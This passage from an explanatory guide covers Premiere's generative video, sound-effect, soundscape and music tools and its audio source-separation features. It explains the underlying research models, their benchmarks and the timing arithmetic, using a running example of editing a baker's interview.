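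Later in 2025, the Chinese developer Sand AI reported 56.0% for its model MAGI-1 with video as the input, but 30.2% with a still. In the same comparison, Kling 1.6 scored 23.6% with a still. These models are older than the ones in Premiere, and Veo 3.1 or Kling 3.0 may do considerably better. The gap between video and still inputs is more likely to last, because a still contains less information about motion.

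The benchmark is also stricter than most edits require. A generated awning can flap differently from the real one without anyone noticing, but if the baker drops a loaf and the next shot shows it landing, the timing and direction have to be right.

### Results in the edit

Hands-on reports of Generate Video are still few, and their conclusions differ. ProVideo Coalition's reviewer got mixed results with the July beta and found it difficult to generate something truly useful, even with reference frames. The reviewer expected the tool to work best for placeholders and perhaps quick b-roll.

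Digital Camera World's *Nearly nine in ten creators accelerate the growth of their business* gives a more favorable account. In a demonstration before the September release, Knoblach sampled a few clips of what looked like a desert in the American Southwest and generated a drone shot to fill a gap. The new shot seemed to come from the same landscape, and its grade matched the footage around it. The writer was impressed but noted that Adobe had picked the examples.

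Both accounts are believable. An aerial desert shot is close to an ideal case for reference frames, because the stills supply the color of the sand and the light, few viewers know where each rock should be, and no face or product has to stay the same. It is good evidence that the tool can match a grade, but little evidence of how it would handle a recognizable street. ProVideo Coalition's test is the better guide to ordinary use because the reviewer wanted clips for an actual edit, though one person's experience with a beta isn't enough to establish a success rate.

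Newer models have not ended the complaints. DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a Chinese comparison from November, tested Kling 4.0, Seedance 2.5 and two other recent models. It opens with complaints from people who use AI video: a lead actor's face changes from one shot to the next, a product comes out worse when the user supplies a reference picture, and the writing on shop signs turns into gibberish. A garbled sign would be enough to spoil a generated shot of the baker's street, because the name over the door is in every recorded shot. An editor can sometimes save such a clip by cropping out the sign or covering it with a still of the real one in After Effects.

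## Generating sound effects and soundscapes

The shot of the baker's hands also needs sound. The dough should slap the table when the hands come down, with some oven hum and street noise underneath. On a film with a sound budget, a Foley artist would watch the shot and perform the slap in time with it, often using something other than dough. *Video-Guided Foley Sound Generation with Multimodal Controls* (Chen, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) mentions coconut shells for horse hooves and celery for breaking bones.

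In Premiere, Generate Sound Effects can supply the slap alone, while Generate Soundscape can add the hum and the street noise as well.

### Performing the slap by voice

For the slap, the editor types "dough slapping on a wooden table" and picks one of the four variations. Unlike video generation, sound generation has no menu of models because Adobe uses only its own models for sound, as ProVideo Coalition noted in July.

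Text prompts can describe a sound well, but they are clumsy for controlling its timing. Suppose the baker slaps the dough 0.8, 1.7 and 3.1 seconds into a four-second shot. With text alone, the editor would probably have to cut the generated slaps apart and move each into place. If the editor instead records three "whacks" while watching the shot, the model should put a slap on each.

Adobe's *Generate sound effects using your voice as a guide* (2025) explains the same feature in the Firefly web application. For example, a user can type "lion roaring" and roar along with a video of a lion. The recording guides only the timing and energy of the effect, and the feature does not make speech or sung lyrics. According to Adobe's *Generate Sound effects* (2026), a guide to Firefly's video editor, the video plays silently during the recording so the user can follow the action. Prompts in that editor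 must be in English, and each variation can last up to 30 seconds, though Premiere's limits may differ.

At the demonstration Digital Camera World attended, Adobe's Anton Knoblach recorded a long "zzzip" for a jacket, and the generated zipper sound followed its cadence. This is fairly easy because a voice can make much the same steady buzz as a zipper. A slap is harder to imitate, but the editor mainly needs to get its timing and force right.

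Prompt wording also matters, and the best wording depends on how the developer trained the model. In *Woosh*, Hadjeres, Ferras and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a network that matches descriptions to sounds. On studio sound effects, the version trained on professional libraries ranked the right sound among its top ten for 66% of descriptions, against 20% for the version trained on public recordings. On everyday recordings with ordinary captions, the public version did better, with 55% against 17%. The professional libraries used short, technical descriptions, so an editor who gets poor results from a full sentence could try a few keywords instead.

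After testing an early beta, ProVideo Coalition's reviewer predicted that many editors would find generated sound effects much more useful than generated video. This is plausible because viewers can compare a generated shopfront with the real one in the previous shot, but few know how the dough in a particular shot actually sounded.

### Turning a voice into three curves

*Sketch2Sound* (Flores García, Nieto and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest public account of how a voice can steer a sound generator. It describes a research model, built at Adobe Research and Northwestern University, that reduces the voice recording to curves for loudness, brightness and pitch. The text prompt still determines what kind of sound the model makes.

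To compute the curves, a program cuts the recording into short frames and measures the strength Mₖ of each frequency fₖ in the frame. A standard formula for loudness in decibels is

loudness = 20 · log₁₀ √((1/K) · Σₖ (aₖ · Mₖ)²)

where K is the number of frequencies. The weights aₖ follow a standard curve called A-weighting, which counts low frequencies less because people hear them less well.

The measure of brightness is the spectral centroid, the average frequency weighted by strength:

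centroid = Σₖ fₖ · Mₖ / Σₖ Mₖ

A dull thud with a strength of 4 at 200 hertz and 1 at 2,000 hertz has a centroid of (800 + 2,000) / 5 = 560 hertz. A hiss with a strength of 1 at 200 hertz and 4 at 6,000 hertz has a centroid of 4,840 hertz and sounds much brighter. The program converts these values to a musical scale, on which each octave covers the same distance.

For pitch, a separate network estimates the probability of each possible note in each frame. The program sets probabilities below 0.1 to zero so that less of the voice's character gets into the result.

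### How the curves steer the noise

The sound generator is a diffusion model that works on compressed audio. Each second consists of 40 frames of 64 numbers, so a frame covers 25 milliseconds. The four-second shot has 160 frames, and the baker's slaps begin at frames 32, 68 and 124. Before each denoising step, the program adds the controls to the noisy sound:

z′ₙ = zₙ + W · cₙ

Here zₙ is the noisy sound in frame n, cₙ holds the control values for the same frame, and W holds weights the model learns in training. A burst of loudness in the recording at frame 32 therefore changes the model's input at frame 32, so the slap occurs at the right time.

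The model trains on ordinary sound effects, so it needs no recordings of people imitating sounds. The program computes each effect's three curves and trains the model to recover the effect from noise with the curves as a guide. The researchers only had to adapt an existing text-to-sound model, which took 40,000 training steps. They also switched off each control at random during training, so the model can work without some of them. For example, the user can leave out the pitch curve for a slap, which has no clear pitch.

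A voice cannot copy every detail of a real sound, so if the model followed a spoken "whack" exactly, the result would sound partly like a person talking. Flores García and colleagues reduce this problem with a median filter, which replaces each value on a curve with the middle value of the frames around it. They vary the filter's size from 1 to 25 frames during training so the model learns to work with both rough and exact curves.

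The filter removes short spikes but keeps longer changes sharp. With a neighborhood of five frames, the middle loudness value in −60, −60, −12, −60, −60 becomes −60, and the click disappears. The main tests used ten frames, or a quarter of a second, so a burst has to last roughly an eighth of a second to remain. Sketch2Sound lets the user choose a smaller neighborhood for short, precise sounds. Adobe's instructions for Firefly don't mention this setting, so an editor whose quick taps disappear could try making them a little longer.

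### What the tests found

The researchers generated 10,000 sounds from a public collection of vocal imitations and compared them with the recordings and descriptions. They measured sound quality with the Fréchet audio distance, or FAD. A network turns every sound into a list of numbers, and a program compares the generated set, g, with a reference set of real sounds, r:

FAD = ‖μg − μr‖² + tr(Σg + Σr − 2(Σg Σr)^½)

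Here μ is a set's average, Σ describes how its numbers vary together, and tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. A lower FAD means the generated sounds are, as a group, more like the real ones, but it doesn't measure whether any single slap is convincing.

| Guidance | Match with the prompt (higher is better) | Loudness error | Brightness error | Pitch error | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
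| Prompt only | 0.273 | 13.4 dB | 10.3 semitones | 13.9 semitones | 2.57 |
| Prompt and loudness | 0.230 | 3.9 dB | 10.4 semitones | 12.5 semitones | 2.69 |
| Prompt and all three curves | 0.211 | 3.6 dB | 4.4 semitones | 1.5 semitones | 2.51 |
| Prompt and all three curves, no filter | 0.152 | 1.9 dB | 3.2 semitones | 0.5 semitones | 3.53 |

Loudness alone provides most of the control over timing and force. The other curves make the sound follow the voice's brightness and pitch, but the sound then matches the prompt somewhat less well. Without the filter, the model copies the voice most closely, but the sounds are worse and fit the prompt least.

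Flores García and colleagues say that adding the controls lowers quality by an almost negligible amount in most cases. However, they report no listening test, and a second version of FAD, based on a different network, shows quality falling slightly as they add controls. The evidence that the sounds follow a voice is therefore stronger than the evidence that listeners would like them.

The controls can also change what is in the sound. When the researchers typed "forest ambience" and supplied a recording with random bursts of loudness, the model turned the bursts into birdsong, because loud moments in forest recordings are often birds. The brightness curve can carry background sound from the user's room into the effect, so it helps to record the voice somewhere quiet.

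### Adobe's account of where the tool came from

Adobe Research (2025) traces Firefly's Generate Sound Effects feature to Project SuperSonic, an experiment that Adobe showed at MAX in October 2024. It does not mention the Sketch2Sound paper, and Adobe does not say that the feature descends from it. Adobe launched the feature in Firefly as a beta in July 2025. By October, Adobe's *Generate sound effects* (2025) described a similar option in Premiere on iPhone, called "Perform the sound".

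The feature is probably still closely related to the paper. Justin Salamon and Oriol Nieto, who present the feature for Adobe Research, are two of the paper's five authors, and its acknowledgments include the designer who appears with them. But Adobe describes the voice as a guide to timing and energy only, which would require little more than the loudness curve, so the product may ignore the brightness and pitch of a performance. Adobe also used the foundation of its sound effects model in Generative Extend for audio, according to Adobe Research's *When audio runs short, Premiere Pro extends ambience and room tone* (2025).

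### Sixteen clips from fifteen seconds of picture

Generate Soundscape does not need a prompt. It uses up to 15 seconds of the video above the marked range to create four tracks, two of ambience and two of sound effects timed to the action. For the baker, one ambience track might contain the sound of the ovens and the other the sound of the street, while the effects tracks contain the slaps and the clatter of trays.

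Each of the four tracks comes in four variations, so the editor gets sixteen clips. Listening to all of them once takes four minutes if each lasts 15 seconds. Picking one variation per track allows 4⁴ = 256 mixes. Adobe presents the result as a starting point for editors.

Adobe does not name the model that creates the tracks in its announcement. Its researchers have published a video-to-audio model called MultiFoley (Chen et al., 2024), but Adobe does not link it to Generate Soundscape. Published models can still show how such a tool might find the moment when the dough hits the table.

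### Finding the moment of impact

*MMAudio* (Cheng, Ishii and colleagues, 2024) gives its model descriptions of the video from two networks. One processes eight frames per second and identifies what is in the scene, such as hands, dough and a wooden table. The other processes 24 frames per second and provides the timing.

The timing network comes from a system that other researchers trained to detect when sound and picture are out of sync. The frame in which the dough stops falling is very useful for that task, while the wall behind the baker is no help because it looks the same throughout. Cheng and colleagues therefore expected the network's output to mark the events that make sounds.

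MMAudio stretches this timing information to match its compressed audio, which has 31.25 frames per second. It then uses the information to adjust the audio network separately in each frame:

outputₙ = normalized(xₙ) · γ(cₙ) + β(cₙ)

Here xₙ is the network's working version of the sound in frame n, and cₙ is mainly the timing information for the same moment. Two small networks, γ and β, turn cₙ into a scale and a shift. When the video shows an impact at 0.8 seconds, the scale and shift change around audio frame 25, and the model has learned to start a sound there.

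Cheng and colleagues tested the method by removing the timing information. The estimated error between sound and picture rose from 0.48 to 0.97 seconds, while measures of sound quality hardly changed.

The rate at which a model samples video frames limits how precisely it can time sounds. Video at 24 frames per second has a frame every 42 milliseconds. MultiFoley samples eight frames per second, or one every 125 milliseconds, and Cheng and colleagues believe this is why it synchronizes less well than MMAudio. Premiere's new Sync to Video button for single effects probably has to solve the same problem, though Adobe has not explained its method.

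### What viewers notice

Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research that people can perceive a timing error as small as 25 milliseconds, which is less than one frame of video at 30 frames per second. The International Telecommunication Union's 1998 recommendation for broadcasters puts the threshold of detection higher, at about 45 milliseconds when the sound is early and 125 when it is late. People are used to late sound because sound from a distant event reaches them after the light does.

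Timing errors are more noticeable with a sharp slap than with a rustling apron, and a voice recording does not guarantee good timing. An editor who waits to see each slap before making a noise will be about a fifth of a second late. Rehearsing the rhythm helps, as does sliding the finished clip along the timeline. Switching Premiere's timeline to audio units lets the editor move a sound by less than a frame.

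### How well the published models do

*FoleyBench* (Dixit, Saito and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve video-to-audio models on 5,000 clips in which the source of the sound is visible. It measured quality with FAD and synchronization with DeSync, an automatic estimate of the offset between sound and picture in seconds. MMAudio was best on both, with a FAD of 8.76 and a DeSync of 0.447. MultiFoley came ninth for quality (22.3) and sixth for synchronization (0.846).

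DeSync can rank models on the same clips, but it can't show whether any of them meets the 25-millisecond standard, and a score of 0.447 doesn't mean that each slap comes 447 milliseconds late. The network behind the measure can only output offsets in steps of 0.2 seconds, eight times the smallest error people can perceive. The network also makes mistakes. When Chen and colleagues measured real soundtracks that they had only compressed and restored, the average was 0.62 seconds, against 0.80 for MultiFoley's output.

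The results for different kinds of clip are more useful to an editor. These are MMAudio's:

| Kind of clip | DeSync (lower is better) | FAD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate impacts, such as a slammed door | 0.390 s | 16.35 |
| All clips without such separate impacts | 0.458 s | 9.02 |
| Foreground action | 0.405 s | 9.77 |
| Background sound, such as wind | 0.636 s | 14.76 |
| Clips 30 seconds long | 0.638 s | 27.5 |

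MMAudio timed separate impacts better than other sounds but made them less realistic. Dixit and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models. The picture shows exactly when the dough lands but gives few clues to how wet it is or how hollow the table sounds. Part of the difference in realism may come from the measure, because FAD tends to be higher for smaller sets of clips.

Text can provide some of the missing information. When Chen and colleagues removed the prompt from MultiFoley, the sounds matched their categories much less well, but synchronization stayed about the same. The model got the timing from the picture and much of the sound's identity from the text. Generate Soundscape takes no prompt from the editor, so it may have trouble producing the right kind of sound unless Adobe's software first writes its own description of the scene.

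Twenty people compared MultiFoley with an older model, FoleyCrafter, on ten videos. They preferred MultiFoley's synchronization 94.5% of the time and its overall result 90.2% of the time. But the researchers had picked videos with clear timing. They also found that MultiFoley confused the timing when a scene had several sound events, as many real scenes do.

Newer models do better. *FoleyGenEx* (2026) reports a clear lead over MultiFoley at continuing a soundtrack, especially in synchronization. *Foley-Omni* (2026) reports a DeSync of 0.16 and an average listener rating of 4.14 for timing, on its own test of complete soundtracks. It also reports that sounds fit together less well when systems generate each kind separately and mix them afterward. Premiere's Generate Soundscape may have the same problem if it makes its four tracks independently, but Adobe does not say whether it does.

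### Mistimed tracks and a squealing rally car

Hands-on evidence for Generate Soundscape is limited. When ProVideo Coalition tried the beta, some tracks were usable, while others were out of sync and "off the mark". If every sound is three frames late, the editor can fix the timing by moving the whole clip. If some sounds are late and others early, the editor has to separate them and move them individually, which takes up much of the time saved.

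A Digital Camera World writer watched Adobe play a video of a rally car in the desert with an entirely generated soundtrack. The article describes the demo right after discussing Generate Soundscape but does not specify which tool made the sound. The writer found the result very impressive but noticed some odd gear changes and tire squeal that was far too strong for a car sliding on dirt.

The gear changes are wrong because a shot from outside the car rarely shows the driver changing gear, so the model has to infer the changes from the car's movement and keep them consistent throughout the clip. When a driver shifts up, the engine suddenly slows although the car's speed barely changes. A drop from 6,000 to 4,500 revolutions per minute lowers the engine's note by about five semitones. If that happens in the middle of a slide, or twice in a second, the car sounds wrong even though no visible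 event is out of sync. An editor could use the voice option of Generate Sound Effects to imitate the engine and control when it gets louder, but the tool may not copy the falling note if it follows only timing and energy.

The squeal was the wrong sound for dirt, and it was also too loud. Tires squeal when rubber repeatedly grips and slips on a hard surface, while a slide on loose dirt mostly produces a rough scrape and the rattle of stones. The model probably generated the usual sound of a sliding car without adjusting enough for the ground, much as Sketch2Sound turned loud moments in a forest into birds. Turning down the track corrects the volume, which is a mixing error, but doesn't replace the wrong sound. If the squeal has its own track, the editor can mute it. If it shares one with the engine, muting removes both, and the editor has to try another variation or generate the track again.

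## Generating music to a set length and tempo

Suppose the editor also cuts a 30-second trailer from the baker's interview and wants music under it. The music has to last as long as the picture, keep a steady beat and come to an end, but it doesn't have to match every movement as a sound effect does. Generate Music lets the editor set the exact length and tempo, and choose between a track that ends and one that loops.

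The editor marks a range on an audio track, as for a sound effect. The range can last from one second to five minutes. The October 2025 beta in Firefly had a limit of 60 seconds, according to The Letter Two's *Adobe Firefly Adds AI-Powered Soundtrack and Speech Generation* (2025). The Generative Media Tool does not support 5.1 surround tracks.

The prompt describes the mood, style or instruments. The Enhance prompt option refines what the editor has typed, and Video to prompt writes a prompt from the picture above the range. The editor can leave the tempo on Auto BPM or enter a number of beats per minute (BPM). The Firefly website offers only slow, medium and fast tempos, but it also has an energy setting that Adobe's steps for Premiere do not include.

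According to ProVideo Coalition, the editor can then select Loop to get music that repeats; otherwise the track has an intro and an outro. Premiere returns four variations, and the one the editor picks becomes an ordinary audio clip. To get four more, the editor changes the prompt or the tempo and generates again.

### What "Video to prompt" leaves out

According to Adobe's *Generate music for videos* (2026), the website's software analyzes an uploaded video and fills in a sentence with a vibe, a style and a purpose, which the user can edit. By default, the music is as long as the video.

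In TechRadar's *Adobe Firefly's new AI music tool is way better than I expected*, Firefly suggested "a calm, thoughtful song with ambient electronic style for a product demonstration" from a 27-second clip for a product review. It generated four tracks within a couple of seconds, which the reviewer found a bit generic. Adding terms such as "jazz" and "cinematic" and raising the energy from low to medium improved them a lot.

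The suggested sentence describes the clip as a whole and contains nothing about when anything happens. Let v be the video and g the software that describes it, so that the prompt is w = g(v). With a length L and a tempo T, the model then picks a track m from the distribution

p(m | w, L, T)

The video can affect the music only through w, because the model doesn't take the video itself as input. If the baker opens the oven at 12.5 seconds in one version of the trailer and at 20 seconds in another, both versions may produce the same prompt, "a warm, gentle acoustic song for a documentary". The model would then have no information for timing a musical change to either moment. The editor can add "builds to a peak after 12 seconds", but Adobe doesn't promise that the model will follow a time given in words.

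Premiere might still give the model the video in some other way, but there is little sign of it. The Sync to Video button is for sound effects only, and Adobe lists no setting that lines music up with cuts. Adobe Research (2025) said the original Firefly tool composes clips that "automatically synchronize with the video", but The Letter Two reported that users of the same beta had to align the music with the action by hand. Both can be true if Adobe Research meant that the track matches the video's length and mood. For now, editors should assume that only length and tempo connect the music to the timing of the picture.

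### Putting a cut on the first beat

Tempo is still a useful control because it determines where the beats can fall. At 120 BPM, each beat lasts 60 / 120 = 0.5 seconds, so the 30-second trailer holds 60 beats. Most popular music groups beats into bars of four, and listeners hear the first beat of each bar as the strongest. The trailer therefore has 15 bars of two seconds each.

Suppose the most important cut, to the open oven, comes at 12.5 seconds. By then 25 beats have passed. Bar 7 begins after 24 beats, at 12 seconds, so the cut falls on its second beat, which is a weaker place for it. For a cut at c seconds to fall on the first beat of a bar, a whole number of bars, k, has to fit before it:

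c = 240 · k / T, so T = 240 · k / c

For c = 12.5, this gives T = 19.2 · k. The table compares some of the results with 120 BPM.

| Tempo | Length of a bar | Where the cut at 12.5 seconds falls | Bars in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76.8 BPM | 3.125 s | First beat of bar 5 | 9.6 |
| 96 BPM | 2.5 s | First beat of bar 6 | 12 |
| 115.2 BPM | 2.083 s | First beat of bar 7 | 14.4 |
| 120 BPM | 2 s | Second beat of bar 7 | 15 |
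| 134.4 BPM | 1.786 s | First beat of bar 8 | 16.8 |

The best choice is 96 BPM, because the cut falls on the first beat of a bar and the trailer ends after a whole number of bars. Ending on a whole bar matters even more for a loop. At 115.2 BPM, a 30-second loop would restart four-tenths of the way through a bar, interrupting the beat at every repeat unless the software adjusted the length.

Even if a cut falls on a strong beat, the music may not change there. Composers often bring in a new instrument or melody after four or eight bars, and at 96 BPM the cut comes after five. At 76.8 BPM it would come after four, but the trailer would then end in the middle of a bar. Even at that tempo, there is no guarantee that any of the four variations would change at the cut.

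The calculation also assumes that the first beat falls at the start of the clip and that the music matches the requested tempo. Adobe gives no tolerance for either. If the music runs at 97 BPM, bar 6 begins at 12.37 seconds, about four frames before the cut at 30 frames per second. The editor can find the beat in the waveform and slide the clip, or slow it down by 1% with Premiere's speed controls, which can preserve the pitch.

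When a video has several important cuts, often no single tempo puts them all on a beat. At 96 BPM, another cut at 19 seconds would come a quarter of a second after the nearest beat. Moving that cut by seven or eight frames may be easier than looking for another tempo.

Changes to the edit cause more trouble. If the trailer grows to 36 seconds, generating again produces different music, which the client may like less. Premiere's older Remix tool rearranges an existing track to fit a new length, usually to within a couple of seconds. It should also work on a generated clip, although it can work poorly on ambient music with no clear beat.

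### Why music is harder than a slap

Unlike a slap on the table, which lasts a fraction of a second, music has to refer back to what came earlier. A tune may return after 32 bars, which is 80 seconds at 96 BPM, and it has to come back in a related key with enough of the same notes for listeners to recognize it. Without such repetition the music seems to wander, but too much makes it sound like a loop.

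To do this, text-to-music models need to process a long stretch of sound at once, so many of them compress the sound heavily. In 2024, Zach Evans and colleagues at Stability AI described a diffusion model that makes tracks of up to four minutes and 45 seconds. It represents each second of music with only 21.5 positions, or about 6,100 for the longest track. Attention then compares about 38 million pairs of positions, against 59 billion for the five-second video in the earlier example. In the researchers' listening tests, the long tracks had a coherent structure.

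The same group had already found a way to produce proper endings. In training, the model receives each excerpt with its start time in seconds and the total length of the piece. It can then learn that music tends to slow down, resolve or fade near the end. A user who asks for 30 seconds gets a piece that finishes at about that point, followed by silence that the software can trim.

Other models, such as Meta's MusicGen (2023), generate music in time order, basing each moment on what came before. They can continue a phrase convincingly, but unless they are given the intended length, they may still be in the middle of a phrase when the time runs out. Since Generate Music offers an outro at any length the editor marks, Adobe's model probably receives the length in some form.

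### Controls that exist in Adobe's research

Adobe's researchers have worked on much finer control than Premiere offers. In *Music ControlNet* (2023), Shih-Lun Wu, Chris Donahue and colleagues observe that words suit properties of a whole track, such as its genre, but not the position of a beat. Their model therefore accepts curves for melody, loudness and rhythm as well as text, much as Sketch2Sound does for sound effects. The user can supply a curve for only part of the track and leave the rest to the model. It followed the melodies it was given 49% more faithfully than MusicGen, with 35 times fewer parameters. With a control like this, the editor could draw a rise in loudness that peaks when the oven opens.

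Zachary Novack and colleagues took another approach in *DITTO* (2024), which leaves the trained model unchanged. Their program searches for starting noise that leads to the wanted result. In simplified form:

best noise = the ε that minimizes ‖h(G(ε, w)) − y‖²

Here G generates music from the noise ε and the prompt w, h measures a property such as loudness over time, and y is the curve the user wants. The program generates a track, measures the error, adjusts the noise and tries again. The researchers used the method to control intensity, melody and musical structure, to make loops, and to replace part of a track while keeping the rest. The repeated attempts take time, but a follow-up, *DITTO-2*, made the process 10 to 20 times faster.

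Generating music from a prompt alone has become very fast. *Presto!*, also by Novack and colleagues, trains a model to finish in fewer denoising steps and to skip some of the network's layers. The resulting model can make 32 seconds of stereo music in 0.435 seconds and runs 10 to 18 times faster than its base model. The short wait in TechRadar's test would fit such a method, although Adobe doesn't say what it uses.

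Nicholas Bryan of Adobe Research is a co-author of all four papers. In 2024, he presented a prototype, Project Music GenAI Control. Videomaker described it in *Adobe previews new generative AI tools for music creation* as offering fine-grained control over the generated audio, and Tom's Guide suggested in *Who needs a piano! Now Adobe lets you create music tracks* that it could come to Premiere. Music generation later reached Premiere, but without a way to shape the music's intensity over time.

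There is less evidence of how good Adobe's music sounds. Florian Grötschla and colleagues compared music generators in 2025, using 6,000 tracks from 12 models. About 2,500 people compared pairs of tracks some 15,000 times, judging musical quality and how well the music fit the prompt. The study came out before Adobe's first public music generator, so it has no score for Firefly. It also didn't test what matters most in an edit, such as whether a track keeps to 96 BPM or ends on time. TechRadar's trial suggests that Firefly makes usable background music and that the prompt matters a lot, but it is one person's opinion of a few tracks.

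### No vocals and no separate instruments

Adobe describes Generate Music as a tool for instrumental background music, so editors who want vocals need another source. Conflicting instructions can also spoil a track. Adobe warns on its website that combining a calm vibe with heavy metal gives unpredictable results, often favoring one over the other.

The finished track is a single clip. Adobe's instructions describe no way to get separate tracks for drums, bass or piano, which musicians call stems, or to rewrite one instrument's part. If the piano in the baker's trailer is right but the drums come in before the baker finishes talking, the editor can turn down the whole clip, cut it or filter out some frequencies, but can't move the drums alone. Asking for "no drums" means generating a new track, probably with a different piano part. Premiere's Enhance Audio can separate music from speech in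 a finished recording, but not one instrument from another.

Generated music is at a disadvantage when a client likes most of a track but wants one thing changed, such as having the drums enter two bars later. A composer could make that change, and a production library may supply stems that would let the editor make it. The main advantages of generated music are speed and a simpler license, since Adobe includes the right to use the music with video in any medium.

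These limits matter less if the track is temporary. Beier (2026), in *Adobe MAX 2026*, recommends generating a cue of about the right length for a rough cut, so that the client can discuss the rhythm instead of a note promising dramatic music. The sound team then gets the approved timings and replaces the cue. However, in an Adobe-supported survey by Berklee College of Music, 32.7% of video creators, musicians and marketers said they used AI-generated music as the final track in published work.

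If a composer replaces the cue, the editor can send it with exact instructions that the music should run 12 bars at 96 BPM and that the oven opens on the first beat of bar 6. The composer can also write a musical change on that beat, which the generator could not place there.

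## Separating and rebalancing recorded sound

The baker's interview also has a problem that generated sound cannot fix. A radio was playing during the shoot, and a customer talked over the last sentence. One microphone picked up everything, so lowering the radio's volume also lowers the baker's voice.

Premiere's newer audio tools handle different parts of this problem:

| Tool | What it starts from | What the editor gets |
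|---|---|---|
| Enhance Audio | One clip containing several kinds of sound | Separate controls for dialogue, music, ambience and effects |
| Separate Sound Source | The same kind of clip | The parts as clips on their own tracks |
| Separate Crosstalk | Two people talking at once on one track | A track for each voice and a third for everything else |
| Auto Ducking, announced as Dynamic Auto Ducking | Speech and music in separate clips | Music that gets quieter under speech |

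To turn down the radio, the editor selects the clip and chooses Enhance Audio in the Properties panel. Besides volume, the dialogue has controls for reverb (the echo of the room) and the amount of speech enhancement. At 0% enhancement, the dialogue keeps its original sound.

Adobe's product page *Create the perfect soundtrack* advertises what Separate Sound Source does without naming it. Digital Production considers separate clips more important than sliders. With separate clips, a sound mixer can process each part differently, and the editor can cut around places where the separation failed.

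### Recovering the parts from their sum

Recovering the parts of a mixed recording is called source separation. A digital recording is a list of numbers, usually 48,000 per second in video work. Each number is the sum of what the sources contributed at that moment:

x(t) = s₁(t) + s₂(t) + … + s_K(t)

The software has only the mixture, x, and needs to find each source, s. If one sample of x is 0.3, the baker may have contributed 0.2 and the radio 0.1, or the baker 0.5 and the radio −0.2. Both fit the sum equally well, so a separation network has to learn what speech and music usually sound like. Developers train it on mixtures made from separate recordings, so they know the right answer.

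Many systems first convert the sound into a grid of short time frames and frequencies. The network then estimates a mask, which gives the share of each cell that belongs to the voice:

recovered voice = mask × recording

The table shows four cells from one moment of the interview. The numbers are invented, and the network sees only the "Recording" column.

| Frequency | Baker | Radio | Recording | Estimated mask | Recovered voice |
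|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Hz | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| 400 Hz | 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 Hz | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3,000 Hz | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The ideal masks would be 0.9, 0.75, 0 and 0.5. These estimates leave a little of the radio at 1,000 hertz and weaken the voice at 3,000 hertz, a region that helps make consonants clear.

The example also assumes that the waves from the baker and the radio rise and fall together. If they were exactly out of step at 3,000 hertz, two waves of strength 2 would cancel and the recording would contain nothing at that frequency. A mask couldn't recover either sound there, because multiplying zero by a mask still gives zero. Some systems generate the separated wave directly instead of using a mask, but they can only estimate what was lost.

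### Why two voices are harder

Speech and music leave different patterns in the grid. Musical notes often hold a steady pitch and follow a beat, while a speaking voice glides in pitch and pauses for breath. Two voices leave much the same patterns, and their frequencies overlap.

Suppose the baker speaks at a pitch of 110 hertz and the customer at 120. Each voice also contains multiples of its pitch, called harmonics. A time frame of 40 milliseconds can separate frequencies only if they are at least roughly 25 hertz apart, so the first two harmonics of each voice blur with those of the other. The baker's twelfth harmonic and the customer's eleventh also overlap, since both fall at 1,320 hertz. The network has to use other clues to separate them, such as how each voice was changing just before.

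In *Separate multiple voices using multiple tracks* (2024), a podcast editor describes trying to separate the voices of two men recorded in an echoing room with SpectraLayers, a specialist audio program. It did not work very well, and the editor blamed the similarity of the voices.

Training a network to separate two unknown speakers is also difficult because the speakers have no natural order, whereas a network for speech and music can always send speech to its first output. If the network puts the customer's voice in the first output and the training program compares that output with the baker's voice, a perfect separation gets a very poor score. The network would then learn to avoid such scores by putting some of both voices in each output.

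Dong Yu and colleagues introduced a solution in 2017, called permutation invariant training. The program compares the outputs with the true voices in both possible orders and keeps the smaller error:

loss = min[E(o₁, A) + E(o₂, B), E(o₁, B) + E(o₂, A)]

Here o₁ and o₂ are the outputs, A is the baker's voice, B is the customer's, and E measures the error. If the first order gives a total error of 9 + 8 = 17 and the second gives 1 + 2 = 3, training uses the smaller total, 3. Training therefore rewards the network for separating the voices, regardless of which voice is in which output.

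Speakers can still swap tracks within a long recording if the software processes it in pieces and joins the pieces wrongly. The baker's voice would then move to the customer's track partway through. Adobe has not explained how Separate Crosstalk works, so editors should listen for such swaps, especially after a pause. Digital Production suggests processing only the few seconds in which people interrupt each other, which leaves less to check.

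Once the voices are separate, the editor can also change their timing. In the baker's interview, the editor could delay the customer's interruption by a second to let the baker finish. CineMontage's *All Mixed Up* describes a podcast series on which the sound designer James David Redding III could not shift overlapping voices because they were on mixed tracks.

### Measuring the result

The usual measure of separation is the signal-to-distortion ratio, or SDR. It compares the energy of the true sound, s, with the energy of the error in the recovered sound, ŝ:

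SDR = 10 · log₁₀(Σ s² / Σ (s − ŝ)²)

Researchers normally calculate the SDR from the sound wave, but the four cells in the table can illustrate the calculation. The baker's voice has an energy of 9² + 6² + 0² + 2² = 121, and the errors have 0² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.8² = 1.05. The SDR is therefore 10 · log₁₀(121 / 1.05), or 20.6 decibels. In the untouched recording, all the sound from the radio counts as error and the SDR is only 5.5 decibels, so separation improves it by about 15 decibels.

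Results on real films are lower. Stefan Uhlich and colleagues reported on a 2023 competition in which systems had to split film sound into dialogue, music and effects. The best entry averaged 8.2 decibels on CDXDB23, a hidden set of film clips, with 14.6 for dialogue, 6.0 for music and 4.0 for effects. At those scores, the error has about 3.5% of the energy of the dialogue and about 40% of the energy of the effects.

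If Adobe's model has similar strengths, keeping the baker and removing the radio should work much better than the reverse. Adobe also suggests muting dialogue, which leaves only the parts that the competition's systems recovered least well.

Training data explains some of the remaining mistakes. In *DnR-nonverbal* (2025), Takuya Hasumi and Yusuke Fujita found that models trained on recordings of people reading aloud tend to classify laughter and screams as sound effects. They reduced the problem by adding such sounds to the speech used in training. An editor who mutes the effects in the baker's interview should check that the baker's laugh is still there.

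Noise and echo make overlapping speech much harder to separate. SpeechBrain, an open-source speech toolkit, reports an improvement of 22.4 decibels for its version of the SepFormer model on WSJ0-2mix, a standard set of clean two-speaker mixtures. On WHAMR!, which adds background noise and echo and is closer to conditions in the bakery, the improvement is 13.7 decibels. Both figures measure improvement in a version of SDR that ignores overall volume.

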